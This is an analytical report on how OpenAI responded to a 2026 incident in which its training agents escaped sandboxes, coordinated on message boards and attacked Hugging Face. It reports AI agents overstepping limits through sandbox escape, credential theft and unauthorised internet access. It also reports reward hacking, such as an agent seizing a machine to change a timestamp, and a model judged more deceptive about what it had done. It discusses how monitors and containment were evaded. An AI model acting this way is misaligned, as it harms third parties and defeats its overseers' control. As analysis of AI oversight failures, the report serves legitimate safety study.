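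The quick alert is the best sign that the August measures had made a difference and that the employees had been right to ask about monitoring, but it is only one case. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the September escape, it found other times when models had reached the internet without permission and nobody had noticed, according to 凤凰网's account of the New York Times report. The account gives no dates. Any cases from before August only confirm that OpenAI had been monitoring too little, but any later ones, in runs that the new system was supposed to cover, would mean that the system had missed them.

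OpenAI had redesigned its network so that one compromised service would not be enough to let an agent out, but a single wrong setting apparently let this one escape. Cotra's argument was about increasingly skilful agents, and this agent may not have needed much skill. A mistake like this is, if anything, more worrying than a skilful escape, because even a company with excellent software will sometimes get a setting wrong. OpenAI has not said whether the error came from the kind of unchecked change to testing tools that Reuters' sources described.

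OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and announced a full review of their unusual behaviour. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

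By then the company was explaining that safeguards had fallen behind the models. In August it said the Hugging Face incident underscored "the urgency to bring safety and security up to model capabilities", according to Fortune. In late September its spokesman acknowledged that it needed to move faster. Beaumont reported that Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders in warning that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems.

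The delay also resulted from OpenAI's own choices. Models improved very fast in 2026, which is a good reason for security to struggle but a weaker excuse for leaving a known monitoring tool off during hacking tests. The company had decided which runs to monitor, and executives had reportedly heard about the gap.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and more prone to going ahead without the user's permission, including by using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

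Jain described a trade-off between these faults and what the company calls laziness. A model that stops at every obstacle is of little use, but one that never gives up may ignore limits on what it is allowed to do. OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less lazy, which also made it somewhat less obedient. The July agents had also been extremely persistent, so it made sense to take excessive persistence seriously.

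The decision is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the August measures are. Unlike the executives who answered the two emails, the company this time put a safety concern ahead of the release date, just before an event where it had often announced new products. But the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had test results, which are harder for executives to dismiss than a complaint about monitoring.

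Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, reported that OpenAI had delayed the model, while 凤凰网, following The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had cancelled its release. The difference turned out to be small for customers, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked by 18 November, when it published *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI therefore gave up one version and probably a month or two of sales, a real but modest loss.

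On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate, like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet meet that standard.

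Such a document might have been useful before the restart of 7 July. It would also give concerned employees something specific to object to. But OpenAI was still working on the framework on 28 September, and the company resumed training three days later.

### Training without the internet

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training and would keep its most advanced models off the internet while they trained. The ban will last until the company thinks it has enough safeguards against unauthorised actions by unreleased models.

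After July, OpenAI closed many of the connections between its test environments and the outside world but kept some it needed to measure performance, record events and check identities. It then used a large amount of computing power to run agents that attacked these environments, a practice called red-teaming. According to 凤凰网's summary of a Bloomberg report, the agents found flaws in almost all the remaining services, each of which gave them some restricted form of internet access. OpenAI said it had since patched software, tightened its network and told suppliers about the flaws. One flaw was in widely used software, so other companies may have had the same problem.

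OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* records that the agents also escaped from specially strengthened virtual machines and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Agents had built their message boards through the same kind of communication. They could still do this after the August changes, which supports Cotra's warning about relying on barriers. But OpenAI found these flaws by looking for them, which is much better than learning about them after another break-in.

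Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, announced on 22 October that they had also discovered several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, according to 华尔街见闻. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, up from dozens in September. OpenAI was still going through old records, and many of the cases may date from before July, so the increase does not mean that the agents were getting worse.

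Banning internet access makes a model easier to contain, but some services must still connect to the training environment so that engineers can run the model and measure what it does. The September escape and the red-teaming results both involved access that OpenAI had not intended to provide, which a ban alone does not prevent. The ban should make monitoring simpler, because any outside connection is suspicious.

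### Corporate security

Most of the measures OpenAI announced in August concerned research systems, which Hacktron's researchers did not need to touch to get into OpenAI's code. Even perfect sandboxes would not have made it harder for them. OpenAI fixed the particular flaws that Hacktron and the Objective-See Foundation reported, but those fixes did not necessarily change the practices that had allowed the flaws.

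Broader changes like these became public mainly in November. The November changes were Sottiaux's initiative, which Reuters presented as the start of a shift in strategy, and the agreement with Hacktron. The bug bounty's higher top reward may attract better researchers, but it would not have got Wardle's report to the right engineers sooner.

| Measure | When OpenAI announced it | Employees' concern about monitoring | Researchers' concern about infrastructure |
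|---|---|---|---|
| Required monitoring of tests and tool-using training | August | Answers it directly | Does not address it |
| 30-minute rule for severe alerts | August | Answers it in part, by making staff act on alerts | Does not address it |
| Stronger sandboxes and network isolation | August | Does not address it | Protects research systems, not staff accounts |
| Withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Does not address it | Does not address it |
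| Training without internet access | October | Does not address it | Does not address it |
| Security work by a quarter of product engineers | November | Unclear | Answers it, at least in part |
| Hacktron's review of outside connections | November | Does not address it | Answers it directly |

Keeping models offline addresses neither complaint, but it may do more to prevent another attack than anything the employees or researchers are known to have asked for. It is harder to tell whether the changes after July addressed the older staff complaint about access to code, because OpenAI has not said how much of its tightening happened in that period.

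### Embedded assessors

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff will assess its work from within: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

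This is a clear improvement on the brief investigation that followed the July incident. Assessors who stay longer can check whether monitoring is running and whether responders follow the 30-minute rule when a release is due.

Some right to redact is reasonable, because an assessor shouldn't publish a flaw before engineers have fixed it. But "confidential" may also cover embarrassing material, such as an employee's email and the reply. The agreed scopes matter at least as much, because an assessor who may study only the models' behaviour could do excellent work and never learn that staff had complained. It would help if employees could take concerns to the assessors without breaking the company's rules on sensitive information, particularly after the dismissal of the three safety researchers.

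### Official inquiries

Government investigators don't need OpenAI to agree to the scope of their inquiries. On 3 August, Alabama and 14 other states asked the company in a letter to preserve its records and stop testing advanced hacking until it could show that it controlled the tests responsibly, according to Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026). On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company for more information.

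Marshall is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's consumer-protection laws, including its law on deceptive trade practices, and has not announced any finding. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the incident a "massive" data breach in its full title. "Massive" is a strong word for the limited data that agents are known to have taken, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. A deception case might depend more on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards while employees were telling executives that monitoring was inadequate. If the emails fall within the states' demand for records, investigators could establish when employees sent them and who replied.

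The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, the Commission could regulate GPT-5.6 Sol as a product but might have little power over the tests in which the model helped attack Hugging Face.

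## Whether heeding the warnings would have prevented the breach

Based on the published evidence, OpenAI's agents would still have reached Hugging Face even if the company had acted on every warning about its corporate systems. Acting on the warnings about testing would have been more likely to prevent the breach, because they concerned things the agents did on the way there.

| Source of the warning | When | Subject | Before the breach of 11–13 July? | Step of the incident it touches |
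|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, to leaders and the board | From before late 2022 | Loose access to code and documents | Yes | No known step |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, to the board | After the intrusion of early 2023 | Theft by foreign governments | Yes | No known step |
| Two employees, to executives | Months before the models got out | Thin monitoring of tests | Yes | The agents' 11 days online without an alert |
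| Check Point Research | By February 2026 | A hidden route out of ChatGPT's isolated environment | Yes | Resembles the escape, but in another system |
| An internal team | Late May 2026 | Message board and forbidden internet access | Yes | The agents' cooperation and escape |
| A monitoring tool | 27 June 2026 | Port sweep | Yes | The agents' control of Artifactory |
| Responders to the outage | 5 July 2026 | Unauthorised administrator on Artifactory | Yes, by six days | The decision to restart the tests |
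| Hacktron | 25 July 2026 | Help forum and single sign-on | No | No known step |
| Objective-See | September 2026 | ChatGPT conversations and browser sessions | No | No known step |
| Three sources, to Reuters | Autumn 2026 | Unchecked changes to testing tools | Unclear whether staff raised it earlier | The weak sandbox |

### Monitoring

OpenAI's own estimate supports the two employees. In its August post, OpenAI said that the chain-of-thought monitoring it was using by then would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the models breached Hugging Face. Responders would then have had time to stop the tests, even if they had taken five and a half hours to begin after the alert, as they did on 19 July.

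A day's notice would not have prevented every break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI has not published the time at which its monitor would have raised the alarm. If it was early on 10 July, that would have been too late to stop the agents from breaking into a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing company, on the morning of 9 July.

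An alert during the attack would have come too late. Agents posted Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data, less time than OpenAI now gives its staff to rule out a false alarm. Once they could run code on one part of Hugging Face's systems, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several parts.

The estimate may also be too generous. After July, OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitor's recall, the share of such behaviour that the monitor catches. OpenAI doesn't say whether the estimate includes these improvements. If so, the company tested the monitor on the same events it had used to improve it, and a monitor from the spring might have done worse. But the July agents were an easy case because they wrote openly about cheating and about whether an attack was unauthorised, so even a cruder monitor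 would probably have flagged plenty.

Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection, because spotting misconduct in one agent's reasoning is easier than raising useful alerts across millions of records. False alarms are a large part of the difficulty. If a test used 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 500, staff would get 60 false alarms, and after a few such tests they might stop reading the alerts.

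In July, though, real alarms would soon have outnumbered false ones. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, all of them through the same server. OpenAI's quick alert in September is also some evidence that its monitoring works outside a retrospective test.

It is harder to know how staff would have responded to an alert. The alert of 27 June led them to the agents, and they still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI's estimate goes only as far as the monitor paging the security team. Someone would still have had to halt the tests, and pausing did not become the default until August.

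The agents' written reasoning might have persuaded responders where a port sweep did not, because planning to attack another company is not a normal part of a hacking test. On 26 June, an agent noted in its reasoning that it seemed to have administrator rights on Artifactory and decided to try creating an account. If executives had agreed to monitor tests when the employees wrote to them, responders would probably also have known about the unauthorised administrator nine days earlier.

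OpenAI could also have watched Artifactory more closely after the outage, without monitoring every test. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called OpenAI's failure to do so "nothing short of negligence", because the company already knew that agents were exploiting that server. That judgment is harsh, since responders had repaired the server and the agents came back through a different flaw. But Williams is right that OpenAI had good reason to expect another attempt. An alert about Artifactory credentials eventually exposed the agents on 19 July.

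Monitoring combined with a duty to pause would probably have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. Monitoring alone would have had closer to an even chance of preventing it, given what staff decided in June. In the reported accounts, the two employees asked about monitoring but not about who could stop a test.

### Infrastructure and shared causes

The flaws that Hacktron found played no known part in the July breach. The agents did not need OpenAI's help forum or its single sign-on to reach the internet, so the breach would have happened even if Hacktron had reported those flaws in June and OpenAI had fixed them the same day. The older complaints about the monorepo and Aschenbrenner's memo concerned outsiders stealing secrets. If OpenAI had taken them seriously in 2023, it might have had more security engineers by 2026, and one of them might have examined the sandboxes closely, but that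 involves too many steps to test.

The complaint about unreviewed testing tools is more relevant, if staff made it in time. A reviewer might have missed the zero-days in Artifactory but could still have objected that OpenAI had given many agents the same login to a server that could contact the internet. OpenAI's tests in the autumn found flaws in almost every remaining service, which suggests that a determined search before July would have found something.

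OpenAI also had the simpler option of blocking its research sandboxes from Artifactory earlier. It began doing so on 20 July and later removed the server from them entirely. If it had done this on 5 July, the agents would have lost their main route to the internet. Tests that needed extra software would have had to wait for a replacement, and some might have been impossible to run.

No investigator has linked Hacktron's break-in to the July incident, so any common cause is an inference from the published accounts. The most plausible one is that minor logins could be used to gain too much access. In June, agents turned an ordinary Artifactory login into an administrator's, and in July, Hacktron's researchers used help-forum logins to reach source code. In both cases, OpenAI relied on one system to limit what a minor login could reach, and had no further check when that system failed.

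Third-party software is a weaker link between the cases. Both began with a flaw in another company's product, but so do many break-ins, and the flaws were different. The forum's server lacked a fix that was already available, whereas nobody could have installed a fix for the Artifactory flaw before Artifactory's maker knew about it.

Some of the evidence points to slow escalation. What the internal team saw in late May did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage, and PromptArmor's bug report took weeks to reach OpenAI's engineers. But OpenAI took less than a day to fix the flaw that Hacktron reported. The first delay happened inside OpenAI and the second at the contractor that sorts its bug reports. Both may have happened because OpenAI was poor at passing on bad news, or they may be unrelated failures.

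### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Security companies had seen AI agents leave their test environments before, and Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reviewed several cases. Snehal Antani, the chief executive of Horizon3.ai, said an early version of his company's agent escaped a co-founder's home network in 2019 through a badly configured firewall and began scanning other systems. At Armadin, another security start-up, an agent tried to break out of the virtual machine hosting an exercise because it reasoned that the answer might be outside.

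A more recent case came from Xbow, which sells agents that test clients' security. In Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the company said it had forgotten to switch on its safety guardrails for a lab test around the end of 2025. Its agent broke into a system and used stolen credentials to explore the target's other services.

The three companies described these cases to Axios in July and August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. The cases make an escape look predictable, but OpenAI's staff may not have known of them beforehand. Antani also told Axios that practitioners were rolling their eyes at the big laboratories' "fear-mongering", a view that may reflect his own milder case, in which an agent only left a home network.

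OpenAI's own experience is better evidence. An anonymous staffer told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and that OpenAI always tried to patch the holes. On 20 July, a day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model escaped its sandbox. In April, Anthropic had also disclosed that an internal deployment of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered because the model emailed one of its researchers.

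The sandbox's weakness was also known. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never fully sealed, because models could connect to a service for downloading packages. Khlaaf had audited systems used in nuclear plants, which are often physically cut off from the internet. An AI company could isolate some hacking tests in the same way, but the agents would then have only the software that staff had installed beforehand.

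OpenAI also knew that its models cheated and that monitoring could catch them. Its researchers had spent about a decade studying reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. In an early example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. In March 2025, 16 months before the breach, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* described how a second model could detect such cheating by reading the first model's reasoning. That July, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, endorsed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, recommended that companies invest in this kind of monitoring. Two employees' request for it in 2026 was therefore reasonable.

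Both publications also described limits. OpenAI's researchers found that punishing a model for its "bad thoughts" mostly taught it to hide its intentions, so a company can't train those thoughts away and expect its monitor to keep working.

The scale of what happened was much harder to foresee. OpenAI described the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking systems together without authorisation. Ajeya Cotra, who studies such behaviour professionally, told Axios she was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer. Nobody is known to have predicted that about 1,200 agents would organise themselves on a package server. But OpenAI did not need to predict this. It had enough reason to expect that some agent would cheat or get out, and monitoring is useful because a company can't predict how.

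### Competing explanations

Critics disagree about why OpenAI did not act sooner. Joshua Saxe and Gary Marcus thought the company was in too much of a hurry. Marcus compared the emails to the evidence in the Ford Pinto scandal of the 1970s, in which critics accused Ford of leaving a dangerous fuel tank in a car to save money. He expected any lawsuit over the agents to feature the story as "Exhibit One", and thought the board should be liable if it did not replace the management.

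The best evidence for this view is that the executives reportedly cited the release schedule as their reason when they answered the employees. The restart on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents had taken over a server, also looks hasty. And the company had financial reasons to hurry. AsiaOne noted that extra security could slow research and complicate OpenAI's plans for a very large stock market listing.

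Marcus's comparison is too strong on the present evidence. Executives had heard that monitoring was inadequate, but that is different from knowing that their models would attack another company. Haste is also a weaker explanation for the July tests than it first appears. The research model that did most of the damage had no release date to meet, and OpenAI's stated reason for leaving tests unmonitored concerned risk rather than speed, although a less hurried company might have judged the risk better.

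Daniel Kokotajlo blamed careless training as well as poor security. OpenAI's findings support his point about training. In one training task, the company told an agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website it had to use offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had far more power than it needed, used this to take full control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward. OpenAI also believes that agents began leaving each other notes partly because it had trained them to work in teams.

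"Careless" may still be unfair, because OpenAI trains at such a scale that some tasks will be broken, and it said it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed. But Kokotajlo's explanation accounts for why the agents kept trying to get out at all, which haste and weak sandboxes do not explain. If he is right, monitoring the tests would have caught the agents in July but would not have made later ones any less inclined to cheat. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about OpenAI's August report, writing that the company treated the problem as mostly prosaic when it was not.

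Others see an industry-wide problem. Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed incidents, and Axios reported one at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions online during a British government evaluation. If so many developers have had the same trouble, OpenAI's management can hardly be the only cause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a non-profit, told Booth that companies should prepare for a world in which even best practices aren't good enough.

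The cases differ, however. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models stole login credentials and uploaded malicious software to legitimate code repositories, which is serious. But IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed enterprise security problem* noted that Irregular, the contractor whose mistake gave both Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access, said Meta's case involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke through a barrier the company had set up deliberately, and did so again after the company repaired the server.

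Comparing the number of incidents is less useful, because a company that searched less thoroughly would appear to have had fewer. OpenAI has the most known cases, but it has also spent months searching its old records and telling the organisations affected.

Experts told Axios that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents came from preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. The industry's record is therefore a poor excuse for any one company, and Anthropic's disclosure in April gave OpenAI one more reason to check its own tests. Several companies quite possibly made similar mistakes because they were racing one another, in which case Saxe and those who blame the industry are describing much the same problem.

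The best explanation for the agents' attack is their training, and they succeeded because containment was weak. OpenAI most plausibly turned down the employees' request because it was in a hurry, but the evidence for this is one reported exchange and a quick restart.

### Hindsight

OpenAI says some early signals should have led to a faster response, "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is fair for part of what happened. The team that saw an agent use a message board in late May did not know that agents would use another one in July to plan an attack, and responders in June presumably had other alerts to deal with. Readers of OpenAI's account today see the few alerts that mattered without the ones that came to nothing.

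But appeals to hindsight can also be used to excuse inaction. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that OpenAI had both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The difference matters because responders knew by 5 July that agents had taken over a server, and the company could have kept the tests off until it understood why.

The same bias affects judgements about the remedy. Now that everyone knows what the agents did, it is easy to imagine a monitor that would have caught them and a responder who would have understood the alert. This bias affects both OpenAI's estimate and the critics who assume that heeding the emails would have been enough. The alert of 27 June is a useful check on both because it shows how staff handled a real warning before they knew the outcome.

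If the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, hindsight might also have misled people by making the executives' answer to the two employees look like a sensible decision to keep a release on schedule, even though the tests would have been just as poorly monitored. The June decision would be easier to judge if OpenAI published how many similar alerts its responders received that month and how many they closed without stopping a test.
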